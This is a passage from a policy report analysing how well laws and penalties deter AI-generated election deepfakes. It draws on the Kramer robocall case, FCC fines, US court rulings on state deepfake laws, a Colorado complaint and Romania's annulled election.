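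A warning letter does its recipient no harm unless a case may follow. Van Orden's cartoon duck suggests that he did not expect a case, or did not mind one. Dan Patrick's campaign removed its football-game ads, but it isn't clear that it did so because of the law. His opponent, Vikki Goodwin, had filed a criminal complaint in September under the Texas statute, but on the ordinary reading the statute's 30-day window had not yet opened. Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Even if police and prosecutors were eager to act, the case might fail over which dates the statute covers.

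Louisiana's act leaves out candidates for federal office, and federal enforcement does little to fill the gap. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign-finance law, has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation. It dropped to three members in the spring of 2025 and for months could not open investigations. In September 2024 it declined to write rules specific to AI, and said that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign applies whatever the technology. It is doubtful whether that ban covers a congressman who posts a deepfake of his opponent under his own name, since he is not pretending to post for her campaign.

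Enforcement seems to fail at different points in the two countries. South Korea has detected thousands of posts but identified few suspects, while the best-known American cases have a named politician and no authority that is clearly able and willing to act. A state office that could fine campaigns for missing labels, as the South Korean commission can, would help the United States more than extra forensic analysts, at least for state and local races. However, courts have already struck down two American deepfake laws, so a new power of this kind would need a narrow legal basis.

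It is less clear whether tracing the 10,000 or so posts in South Korea is worth paying for. If most came from harmless fans, tracing them would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on the deliberate deceptions among them. If many came from a few organised accounts, tracing is worthwhile because each account identified removes a large source. The commission could find out fairly cheaply by counting the accounts behind its requests.

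### More detection and lawful speech

Making punishment more certain means finding more illegal posts, which usually requires examining more legal ones too. Officials at the South Korean commission say that people often ask them why they interfere with posts that fans made to show support. Some politicians there argue that AI makes campaigning cheaper, and that the authorities cannot realistically police everything supporters make. Private chats raise a greater worry, because nobody can search them without reading the messages of many people who have done nothing wrong.

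If 5% of the 10,319 deletion requests were mistaken, the commission asked for the removal of more than 500 lawful public posts in one campaign. The people who posted them would have had little time to object before the vote. The operator of the women's website objected and won, but only long after the election.

Supporters of stronger enforcement can reply that detection is only one of the four links. South Korea could make punishment more certain by following up on posts it has already found, and in cases like Van Orden's no further detection is needed. An election authority can also limit its checks to ads from registered campaigns, which are already public, and otherwise wait for complaints. This would miss most of what happens in private chats, which a free country may have to accept.

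Identifying who is behind an anonymous account can itself harm free speech. Investigators usually need the platform or internet provider to hand over the user's details, and a satirist can lose their anonymity this way even if the authorities then drop the case. Requiring a judge to agree first that the post is probably an offence would protect most satirists, but it would also slow investigations that have to finish within six months of the vote.

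The chance of punishment depends heavily on how widely the law defines the offence. South Korea's ban treats a fan's labelled tribute and a fabricated scandal as the same kind of violation, so enforcement staff have to look for both. A law covering only realistic fakes that deceive voters would leave fewer posts to find, but officials would have to judge each one more carefully, and convictions would be harder to win, as in Maryland. Higher penalties also conflict with free speech, because a mistaken conviction harms a satirist far more than the mistaken deletion of a post.

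## What penalties cost offenders in practice

An offender can be detected, identified, pursued and found liable, and still bear little of the penalty the law allows. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden robocalls, is the best-documented American example. Investigators identified him within weeks, and he admitted making the calls. He faced decades in prison and a $6 million fine, but in November 2025 he was free and said he would pay nothing.

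### The Biden robocalls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, investigated the calls. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script, and a street magician used commercial voice-cloning software to record it for $150. On 21 January 2024, two days before the primary, a calling firm placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters. On Kramer's instructions, the calls displayed the phone number of a local Democrat who was running a write-in campaign for Biden.

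Kramer apparently expected to stay anonymous. The next morning he sent the magician a news story about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh", and later told him that nobody could trace a call made with a false number. An industry group soon traced some of the calls to the carrier, Lingo Telecom. Seventeen days after the calls, a company further up the chain named Kramer as the client in its reply to a subpoena. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. The chance of being identified was high, but Kramer seems to have thought it was close to zero, so a higher maximum penalty would probably not have stopped him.

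Kramer, however, testified that he made the calls to warn people about unregulated AI and considered them his good deed for the year, the news agency AP reports in *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls that mimicked Biden*. A person with that motive might be hard to deter with any penalty. But Kramer stayed silent for weeks, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to warn the public.

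New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Kramer did not deny making the calls, but argued that the voter-suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, which the state had held in defiance of the Democratic National Committee. Powers Gardner and Cleland report that the defence also relied on Biden not being a declared candidate on the ballot.

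The FCC used a law against sending false caller-ID information with intent to defraud or cause harm, so its case did not depend on the fake voice. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer never gave a substantive reply.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, also sued Kramer. He did not appear in court, so in November 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment against him.

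| Case | Penalty threatened or sought | Outcome | What the offender has borne |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire against Kramer | Up to seven years in prison on each felony count and one year on each other count | Acquittal | No sentence, but a year under indictment and a trial |
| FCC against Kramer | $6 million | Order for the full amount, September 2024 | Nothing, as he refuses to pay |
| Voters against Kramer | Damages and a ban | $7,500 to each of three voters, and a nationwide ban on repeating the conduct | The ban, as he refuses to pay |
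| FCC against Lingo Telecom | $2 million | Settlement for $1 million, August 2024 | $1 million under the agreement, plus stricter checks on calls and customers |

The $22,500 for the voters is the smallest sum in the table, but it is the only money a court has ordered Kramer to pay. The voters can ask a court to take it from his bank account or wages. Their lawyers said they would explore further action if he did not pay, although pursuing a debtor in another state can use up much of a sum that size. The ban may matter more, because if Kramer made similar calls again, a judge could hold him in contempt of court without prosecutors having to prove voter suppression.

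Lingo was much easier to punish than Kramer. The FCC proposed its fine in May 2024, and the company settled within three months, although it had complained that the FCC was applying new rules retroactively, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters agrees*. Lingo had reasons to settle that Kramer lacked. As a telephone carrier, it has to deal with the FCC for as long as it stays in business. The FCC had also announced in February that other carriers could block all of Lingo's traffic if it did not stop illegal calls within 48 hours. Blocking could have driven away Lingo's customers long before any court considered a fine.

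### Fines that nobody has to pay yet

Kramer's refusal to pay the FCC is lawful. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. AT&T*, which concerned fines on phone companies for mishandling customers' location data. AT&T argued that the FCC's procedure violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in many civil cases. The Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one because the FCC's orders are not binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains.

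Someone the FCC fines can pay and appeal, or do nothing. If the person does nothing, the FCC can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which may sue within five years of the order but, the U.S. Supreme Court noted, does not have to. Any trial starts over, with a jury if the defendant wants one, "as if the Commission never found any facts at all", according to the opinion quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Until the government wins, the fine accrues no interest, refusing to pay carries no penalty, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid amount against the person in other proceedings.

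The government therefore has until September 2029 to sue Kramer, and it does not appear to have done so yet. If it sues, it will have to prove the FCC's findings to a new jury. That should be easier than proving the criminal case, since Kramer has admitted choosing the false number and the status of the primary matters less to a caller-ID offence.

Of the links that determine certainty, an FCC order belongs to pursuit, because the offender becomes liable only when the government wins in court. Suppose the Justice Department sues over one unpaid order in ten, wins four of every five suits, and can collect $500,000 from a consultant. A consultant who has received a $6 million order should then expect to lose 0.1 × 0.8 × $500,000, or $40,000. That is less than half of the $100,000 fee in the earlier robocall example. The expected loss is even lower before the order, because the FCC might never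 identify the consultant.

The Congressional Research Service expects that more recipients may now refuse to pay and wait to see if the government sues. It adds that many will still pay because lawsuits are expensive and companies worry about their reputation. An established carrier will probably weigh legal expenses and reputation differently from a consultant who is already notorious.

The ruling does not directly restrict a state election office that fines campaigns for unlabelled deepfakes, because the Seventh Amendment's jury guarantee does not apply to the states, though state constitutions often have their own. A fine on a campaign that plans to run again is presumably easier to collect than one on Kramer.

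### Fines that offenders cannot pay

A binding judgment also costs an offender only what someone can collect. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had ordered $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, or about $33 per million dollars. At that rate, a $6 million fine would cost the offender $195 on average, slightly more than the price of the Biden recording. The data are old, and two orders, for $120 million and $82 million, made up nearly all of the fines. Still, the data show that offenders can pay far less than the fines announced.

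An offender is judgment-proof when they have too little collectible money to pay a fine. Fines of $500,000, $6 million and $60 million all cost a consultant with $500,000 the same amount. In practice, the most a fine can collect is less than the offender's total wealth, because the law usually protects part of a debtor's home, pension and wages, and because a debtor has time to move money.

Beyond this limit, further offences also add nothing to what an offender pays. Under the FCC's formula of $2,000 per verified call, a fine reaches $500,000 after 250 calls. A consultant with only $500,000 who has made 250 calls has no financial reason to stop before making 10,000. This weakens the case for combining rare enforcement with very high fines, which Becker's model favours under certain conditions.

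Below the limit, non-payment is a much smaller problem. Traxler and Dušek (2025), in *Fines, nonpayment, and revenues*, measured how drivers' payments respond to jumps in speeding fines and to reforms that changed their size. A 10% higher fine reduced the share of drivers who paid on time by 1.2 percentage points. Revenue still rose by about 9%, and each extra dollar of fine brought in roughly 60 cents within 15 days. Some of the remainder presumably arrived later.

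The speeding results support raising small fines. If Louisiana increased its $2,500 fine for a cloned-voice call to $10,000, a few more offenders would fail to pay, but the state would probably collect most of the increase. But those results come from modest changes to fines that nearly every driver could afford, so they can't justify raising fines from thousands of dollars to millions. The FCC's record suggests that collection collapses somewhere in that range.

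Smaller fines would leave poor offenders with little to lose, so the usual answer is a penalty other than money. A court can ban a consultant from political calling, as the judge in the voters' lawsuit partly did, or send the offender to prison. Prison works on people without money, but it requires a criminal conviction, which is harder to obtain.

### Heavier penalties and fewer convictions

In his 1991 article *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, the economist James Andreoni argued that the severity of a penalty affects its certainty. He reasoned that people who decide guilt care about convicting the innocent, and that this mistake becomes worse as the penalty grows, so they will want stronger evidence before imposing a heavy penalty. The deterrence calculations so far in this report have left out this effect and assumed that a legislature can change certainty and severity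 separately.

A simple version of the argument uses three numbers. Let q be the jury's estimate of the probability that the defendant is guilty, W the harm that the jury sees in convicting an innocent person, and A the harm it sees in acquitting a guilty one. The jury convicts if the expected harm of acquitting is greater:

qA > (1 − q)W, which is the same as q > W/(A + W)

If a jury considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, it has to be more than 90% sure of guilt to convict. If a heavier penalty makes a wrongful conviction eighteen times as bad, the jury has to be about 95% sure, and defendants it is 92% sure are guilty go free. This argument depends on the heavier penalty raising the harm of a wrongful conviction by a larger factor than the harm of a wrongful acquittal. A juror who thinks that a long sentence reflects a terrible crime may also think it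 worse to let a guilty person go, and the two effects could cancel out.

Heavier penalties can deter more people even when they reduce convictions. The consultant in the earlier example, who gets $100,000 for a robocall, breaks even when the fine is $200,000 and the chance of being fined is 50%. If the legislature doubles the fine, the expected penalty rises as long as that chance stays above 25%. If the harsher fine lowers the chance to 30%, the expected penalty is $120,000, but at 20% it is only $80,000 and the call becomes profitable.

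In a 2018 article called *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson used criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1715 and 1900 to test whether severe punishments make juries less willing to convict. Punishments suddenly became lighter at two points. Britain could not transport convicts to its American colonies during the Revolution, and in the nineteenth century Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another. Juries generally became more willing to convict after punishments fell, especially when the death penalty ended. This is good evidence that more severe penalties can make conviction less certain. However, convicting a thief who might be hanged is a much harder choice for a jury than convicting someone over a robocall.

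Modern American jurors usually don't know what sentence a conviction would bring, so the mechanism in Andreoni's theory may now work mainly through prosecutors and judges, who do know. Kramer's acquittal is weak evidence for the theory because juries do not give reasons, and this one heard a specific legal argument that the charges did not fit the facts.

Severe penalties can also make punishment less certain, because people fight harder when they have more to lose. Kramer went to New Hampshire and testified when he faced years in prison, but he ignored the FCC and did not appear in the voters' lawsuit. Prosecutors who want a prison sentence also have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas most civil cases only require showing that a claim is more likely true than not. A legislature that turns a civil fine into a crime therefore makes the offence harder to prove, even if the definition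 stays the same.

### Courts and broad laws

If a court blocks a law, the certainty of punishment under it falls to zero, however severe its penalties. Election-deepfake laws in the United States are at serious risk of being blocked because the First Amendment protects most political speech, including many lies.

Judge John Mendez struck down two California laws in 2025, including AB 2839, which banned "materially deceptive" content. In *Kohls v. Bonta* he held that AB 2839 discriminated by content, so the state had to show a compelling reason for the law and use the least restrictive means available. The law failed this test, known as strict scrutiny, partly because the victims of a fake could respond with speech of their own.

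The other law, AB 2655, required social media companies to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The challengers had also argued that it would chill political speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. A court struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026.

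The size of the penalty does not seem to have decided the AB 2839 case, and a smaller one would probably not have saved a law that covered parody. Still, severe penalties and broad wording make each other worse, because a satirist who cannot tell whether a law applies will be more cautious if the penalty is prison. Montana's law, for example, carries criminal as well as civil penalties.

Montana's 2025 law requires a disclaimer on ads with AI-generated content that depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters in the 60 days before an election, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, runs ads for a political committee called Accountability in State Government, which sent out AI-generated mailers criticising legislators' voting records. Some showed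 candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins to symbolise bills they had supported, and another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. The committee's lawyers describe the mailers this way in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026).

Nobody would mistake the gas pump image for a real event, but a voter might believe that a candidate had posed with the flag. Janet Ellis, the state senator who sponsored the law, objected that the mailers started from real images of the candidates. She added that the law did not forbid the mailers but only required disclosure, as KTVQ reports in *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*.

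Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices. The commissioner moved to drop the complaints shortly before a court hearing in August 2026, according to the institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. Judge Susan Watters still ruled on 16 September that the law probably violates the First Amendment, and she barred the state from enforcing it against Bartel and his committee, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. The order is not a final judgment, and other campaigns in Montana still have to follow the law, but few will expect the state to pursue them now.

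Minnesota's law is harsher than California's was, and it has survived so far. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election or a party's nominating convention is a crime if the person knows it is fake and intends to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the result. Courts have not yet decided whether the law violates the First Amendment, because the challengers have run into procedural obstacles.

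Christopher Kohls, who also sued California, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, challenged Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes. Kohls had made an AI-generated video of Kamala Harris and labelled it as parody. Elon Musk shared it without mentioning the label, and Franson shared Musk's post. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that Kohls lacked standing. The law did not threaten him enough for him to sue, because it covers only videos that a reasonable person would take for real (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). Franson lost her request to block the law during the lawsuit because she had waited 16 months to make it (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

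Musk's company X has its own lawsuit, but in July 2025 the judge put its constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal ended, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December she rejected X's Section 230 claim because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. The Eighth Circuit has since refused to rehear Kohls's case, and the trial court may now coordinate the two challenges, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

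In Montana, Watters accepted that Bartel had good reason to fear enforcement because of the complaints against him and the commissioner's response. In Minnesota, Kohls and X could not show a comparable threat. Active enforcement makes penalties more certain, but it also helps challengers get into court, so a state that plans to enforce its deepfake law vigorously needs one that can survive a lawsuit. A law that nobody enforces may stay on the books for years.

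### Narrow offences and what they miss

Powers Gardner and Cleland conclude that legislatures should punish specific deceptions whatever technology the offender uses. They list lies about when, where and how to vote, impersonation of candidates or election officials, fake endorsements, and hiding who paid for a message. Prosecutors would have to prove that the offender knew the message was false and meant to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The offences would apply shortly before an election and mainly to candidates, campaigns, committees and paid consultants.

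Such laws are more likely to survive because they resemble the bans on fraud and impersonation that courts have long accepted. The Californian court suggested that a narrow ban on false statements about voting procedures could be constitutional. A ban on false polling dates also covers both cloned voices and hired actors, and the legislature doesn't have to update it when the software changes. Texas's 2019 deepfake law is fairly narrow and still stands, though nobody has challenged it as thoroughly as California's. A Texas appeals court struck down a broader neighboring provision.

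Critics of narrow laws can argue that such laws would miss most of the harm. None of the four categories clearly covers altered footage of ballot counting, which worries election officials more than fake candidate ads. Dan Patrick's ad with the "taxes" shirt does not fit easily either, unless a court treats any fake image of a candidate as impersonation. Anonymous partisans would mostly escape penalties, because the offences apply mainly to campaigns and consultants.

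Narrow offences can also fail in the cases they seem designed for. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and candidate impersonation, and his defence exploited the exact wording of both laws. Federal prosecutors have used a Reconstruction-era conspiracy law against people who deceive voters. Douglass Mackey was convicted under that law for posting fake ads in 2016 that told Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by text message, but an appeals court overturned his conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy. These laws predate AI voice cloning and were not written for such cases. A modern ban on false voting instructions could close these gaps, though it would need clear rules for unofficial primaries and people who act alone.

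Much of the disagreement depends on the share of harmful deception that a law covers and its chance of surviving in court. Suppose a broad law covers all harmful deepfakes and has a 50% chance of surviving, while a narrow one covers 40% and has a 90% chance. On average, the broad law then covers 50% of harmful deepfakes and the narrow one 36%. The narrow law covers more on average only if the broad law's chance of surviving is below 36%. Recent rulings make that plausible for laws as broad as AB 2839, but less so for disclosure laws, which courts have generally viewed more favorably than bans. This comparison also leaves out the burden on lawful speakers, which is greater under a broad law even if the state eventually wins.

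Disclosure laws could cover some of the gap if they applied to all AI-generated campaign ads, rather than mainly to negative ones as Montana's did. Fabricated footage of ballot counting may need a separate offence. A ban on knowingly faking evidence of how officials counted votes would be close to the rules on voting procedures that the Californian court was willing to consider. It would not depend on any candidate's reputation, but prosecutors would still have to find whoever altered the video and prove that they knew it was false.

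## Penalties that arrive after the vote

Steve Kramer received no penalty before New Hampshire voted. The FCC fined him eight months after the robocalls, a jury acquitted him after 17 months, and a judge ruled for the three voters who sued him after 22 months. For most crimes, such delays weaken a penalty but don't make it pointless, because a late judgment can still take back the gain. For example, a tax authority that catches an evader after four years can still collect the unpaid tax.

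A late judgment rarely undoes the gain from election deception. After polling day, nobody can tell which voters a fake persuaded, and the winner takes office while investigators are still working. The speed of punishment therefore matters more here than for most crimes. Unless the law removes the winner from office, the offender keeps the gain, and the penalty has to outweigh it.

### What delay is worth to an offender

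Nagin points out that delay can strengthen or weaken the deterrent effect of prison but always favours the offender when the penalty is a fine. Some people would rather start an unavoidable sentence now than dread it for two years, while others would prefer two more years of freedom. An offender who is fined can keep the money invested until payment is due.

Economists measure the advantage by discounting, which converts a future sum into its present value. A fine F payable after t years, at a yearly discount rate r, has a present value of

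F / (1 + r)^t

A consultant who earns $100,000 from a robocall breaks even if there is a 50% chance of an immediate $200,000 fine. If the fine is due two years later and the consultant discounts at 5% a year, its present value is about $181,400. The expected penalty falls to $90,700, so the call becomes profitable. The fine would have to be $220,500 for the consultant to break even again. A more impatient consultant, who values money a year away at four-fifths of its value today, would break even at $312,500.

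Legislatures can offset ordinary discounting by charging interest from the date of the offence, but FCC fines carry no interest until the government wins in court. Interest at market rates would hardly affect the impatient consultant, though, and it would not solve the other problems of delay. Over two years, witnesses forget, offenders move money, and prosecutors turn to newer cases, which makes a penalty less certain.

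Winning office can make a penalty even less certain. Suppose a candidate values a seat at $1 million and expects a fake to raise the chance of winning from 45% to 50%, a gain worth $50,000. A $150,000 fine due in two years, with a 40% chance of being imposed, has an expected cost of about $54,400 at a 5% discount rate, which is just enough to deter. But suppose a winner faces only a 20% chance of the fine, because prosecutors hesitate to pursue someone voters have just chosen and because donors pay for better lawyers. Since the candidate expects to win half the time, the average chance of the fine falls to 30% and its expected cost to about $40,800. That is less than the $50,000 gain, so the same fine no longer deters.

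South Korean prosecutors indicted 138 winning candidates, which shows that prosecutors do not always hesitate to charge winners. A law that strips winners of their seats can also make them easier to deter than losers.

### A Colorado complaint that outlasted the campaign

In June 2026 the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, posted a 45-second video opposing Proposition NN, a Colorado ballot measure that would let the state keep more tax revenue for schools. In the video, an AI-generated likeness of Senator Cathy Kipp, who had sponsored the measure, worked as a grocery cashier and refused to give a customer change. A small line of text, visible for about three seconds, read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" Kipp, who was running for re-election, complained to the secretary of state. *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law* (Wilson,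 2026) reports that hers was the first complaint under Colorado's 2024 deepfake law to be filed within the required period.

| Date in 2026 | Days from the vote | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June | More than 120 before | The institute posts the video |
| 5 August | 90 before | Kipp files her complaint |
| 19 August | 76 before | The state decides to investigate, with a deadline of 18 September |
| 24 August | 71 before | The video is still online |
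| September | 34 to 63 before | The state's Elections Division takes up the case against the institute |
| Week of 13 October | About 21 before | Early voting starts |
| 3 November | 0 | Voters approve Proposition NN |
| 25 November | 22 after | Local press reports the dismissal of the complaint |

The hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed with the Elections Division that the label was too small and too brief. But he dismissed the complaint because the law exempts satire and parody, according to *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026), a report by the Denver local news site Focal News. The law does not define either word, so he had to interpret them himself. The division had argued that the video was plain political advocacy and did not parody anything Kipp had said or done. Kipp cannot refile the complaint, and two other deepfake complaints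 were still awaiting review when the dismissal became public.

The complaint took 112 days from filing to reported dismissal, and the procedure can go on after a hearing officer has ruled. Colorado's *Elections Division of the Secretary of State v. Colin Larson*, a campaign-finance case that did not involve deepfakes, began with complaints from 2022, became a hearing case in 2023 and then went to the deputy secretary of state after the accused brought a challenge. Little in Kipp's case required months of investigation. The institute had posted the video on its own accounts, and anyone could measure the label. The main dispute was whether the video counted as parody, which a hearing officer could have decided in August. A quick ruling would also have helped the institute, which spent the whole campaign under an accusation that proved unfounded.

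A win for Kipp might not have cost the institute much either. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) sets the minimum fine for an unlabelled deepfake at $100, or at 10% of the promotion spending if someone paid to promote it. A hearing officer may impose more to deter future violations. The minimum for a campaign that spent $50,000 promoting a fake would be $5,000, which the campaign could treat as an added advertising cost.

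### How a 30-day window decides what the law covers

Texas law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and cause its publication or distribution within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The 2026 election was on 3 November, so on the ordinary reading the window opened on 4 October. Vikki Goodwin, Dan Patrick's opponent, wanted to count back from the start of early voting on 19 October. That would open the window on 19 September, the day she filed her complaint with the Travis County sheriff over two of Patrick's AI-generated ads.

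The ads disappeared from Patrick's X account the next day, according to Goodwin's communications director, quoted in Leggio's (2026) *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*. Goodwin's side called the removal an admission of guilt. Patrick's spokesman said the ads were parody and the campaign had published none of them within 30 days of the election. No court had ruled on either claim when the ads came down. The complaint may have prompted the removal, but a campaign that believed it was safe until 4 October also had a reason to delete the ads before then.

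Under the ordinary reading, a campaign can run a deceptive video all September with no risk under this law and take it down on 3 October. Texas election offices send out mail ballots around then, so some people may vote soon after seeing it. Raising the maximum sentence would not change this, because the chance of punishment under this law is zero outside the window.

A law's verbs also matter. Colorado forbids people to "display" an unlabelled deepfake during its window, which apparently allowed the state to pursue a video posted in June and left online. It is less clear whether leaving an old post up counts as publishing or distributing it in Texas. Patrick deleted his post, so the question did not arise.

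Longer windows catch more deception but restrict more speech. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a federal judge rejected Hawaii's law, which covered February to November of every election year and threatened jail. The judge found that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections. A middle course would be to start the window 30 days before the first ballots go out, which would fit how people now vote without covering most of the year.

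### Remedies that can act before the vote

Several remedies can limit the gain from a fake before election day. Nobody has measured how often each one makes mistakes with election deepfakes, so the comparison of errors below is based on how the procedures work.

| Remedy | Speed | Likely errors | Risk to lawful speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown by a platform, on request | Hours to two weeks | High, because nobody hears the author first | High: lawful posts vanish during the campaign |
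| Expedited hearing by an election agency | Days to weeks, if the law sets a deadline | Moderate, because both sides can argue | Moderate, and lower if removal waits for the ruling |
| Court injunction | Days to weeks | Lower, because a judge weighs evidence | High if the judge is wrong, because contempt penalties back the order |
| Forced label or correction | As fast as the decision behind it | The same as for that decision | Lower, because the material stays up, but the state dictates words |

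Takedowns are the fastest option, but overseas platforms were so slow to delete flagged South Korean posts that a request made two weeks before the vote might come too late.

The recent American complaints are a reason not to rely on first impressions. Colorado's Elections Division considered Kipp's case a violation, but the hearing officer disagreed. In Montana, the state's election regulator received three complaints about Dan Bartel's mailers on 28 April and 4 May (Gallus, 2026, *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus*). The regulator filed that sworn statement on 20 August, well after the June primary, and concluded that the mailers were satire. All four complaints ended in the speaker's favour. Four cases are too few to establish an error rate, and people with clear violations may remove the material before anyone rules. Still, if the Colorado officials could have ordered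 a takedown in September, they would have removed a lawful video during the campaign.

Colorado has a quicker route than the one Kipp took. A depicted candidate may ask a court for an injunction against further distribution, and the court must hear the case "at the earliest practical time". The candidate must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The higher standard reduces mistakes, but a candidate with two weeks left may not be able to meet it. American courts are also very reluctant to forbid speech before a final judgment.

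Fast court orders can also protect the accused. In September, the judge blocked Montana from enforcing its law against Bartel, and voters could expect more AI in campaign ads in the following weeks, according to Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*. Bartel got a remedy before the general election, but the candidates who complained got none before the primary.

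Forced labels and corrections leave the material available, so a mistaken order does less damage. Some speakers still object to them. The Babylon Bee (2026), a satirical publication, told a federal court in August that it would not put New Mexico's required disclaimer on any of its videos. Labels can ruin satire by announcing the joke. They may also do little for the victim. Walker cites the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who thinks AI attack ads can work even when viewers know they are fake.

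Publicity sometimes works faster than any formal remedy. In Oregon, a political committee opposing Julia Brim-Edwards, a candidate for Multnomah County chair, posted a photo in which she looked older and grimmer than in the TV interview it resembled. A supporter of Brim-Edwards filed a complaint on Monday, 19 October. A reporter asked one of the committee's main donors about it the next day, and the committee removed the photo from its website, according to OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026). The donor said that the designer had used Photoshop rather than AI, although the file's data indicated a Google AI tool. The committee received no legal penalty, and the photo was still on Instagram on Wednesday afternoon.

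### Annulling an election

Annulling an election takes away what manipulation gained. On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled the presidential election two days before the runoff, when Romanians abroad had already started voting. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in earlier polls, had won the first round with about 23% of the vote. Declassified intelligence documents described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers promoting him, although he had declared no campaign spending. The court mentioned AI in its reasoning but based its decision mainly on hidden promotion and undeclared money. Romanians voted again in May 2025, without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from running.

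Annulment is an appealing alternative to late fines because a candidate who expects to lose a stolen victory has much less reason to steal it. But it also penalises voters, more than nine million of them in Romania, and every candidate who followed the rules. Courts can therefore use it only rarely, which keeps its certainty low. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, responded to the Romanian ruling by saying that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely solely on classified intelligence.

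A court would also struggle to establish whether a fake changed the result, since one that reached a million people may have changed few votes. Annulment could reward some offenders. A foreign operation that wants to discredit an election succeeds if a court cancels the vote, and a losing party could plant fakes that favour its rival to get the result annulled. There is also a risk of blaming the wrong party. Two weeks after the Romanian ruling, the investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting him.

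### Fast and small, or late and large

The best-known test of quick, modest punishment is HOPE, a Hawaiian probation programme that sent people to jail for a few days almost every time they missed an appointment or failed a drug test. In a randomised trial that Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported in 2009, participants were 55% less likely than ordinary probationers to be arrested for a new crime within a year. A later trial of more than 1,500 probationers in four other states found no overall reduction in reoffending. Quick, certain punishment evidently does not work everywhere, and these programmes depended on officers who already supervised the offenders.

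The small speeding tickets in Říčany worked better, and election enforcement offers weaker but more direct evidence. Campaigns in Texas and Oregon removed material within a day or so of a complaint, and the Ulsan mayoral candidate withdrew two weeks after the complaint against him. None of these campaigns had yet received a penalty, and in each case everyone knew who was responsible.

A quick remedy also reduces the late penalty needed for deterrence. Suppose a fake is worth $100,000 to a campaign if it circulates until election day, but only $25,000 if an order removes it after a quarter of its potential audience has seen it. With a 50% chance of a later fine, the fine needed to deter the campaign falls from $200,000 to $50,000. The smaller fine is easier to collect and would do less harm to a satirist fined by mistake.

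However, an offender who faces only a takedown keeps the $25,000. Making another fake costs almost nothing, so a campaign could post one every week and delete each when ordered. Quick removal therefore needs to be combined with a fine, preferably one that rises with each repeat offense.

Quick remedies don't help against a fake released on the last weekend before a vote. Investigators learned Kramer's name about two weeks after the primary his robocalls targeted. Only a later penalty can deter that kind of call, and it has to be large enough to outweigh the whole gain. Legislatures could therefore reserve their heaviest fines for deception in the final days before voting, and rely earlier in the campaign on hearings that finish in time for the ruling to matter.

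## Wealthy offenders and fines that cost them little

A $10,000 fine is 20% of the wealth of a consultant with $50,000 and 0.02% of the wealth of a donor with $50 million. The consultant might have to sell a car to pay it, while the donor, or a candidate's committee with a large budget, can treat it as a campaign expense.

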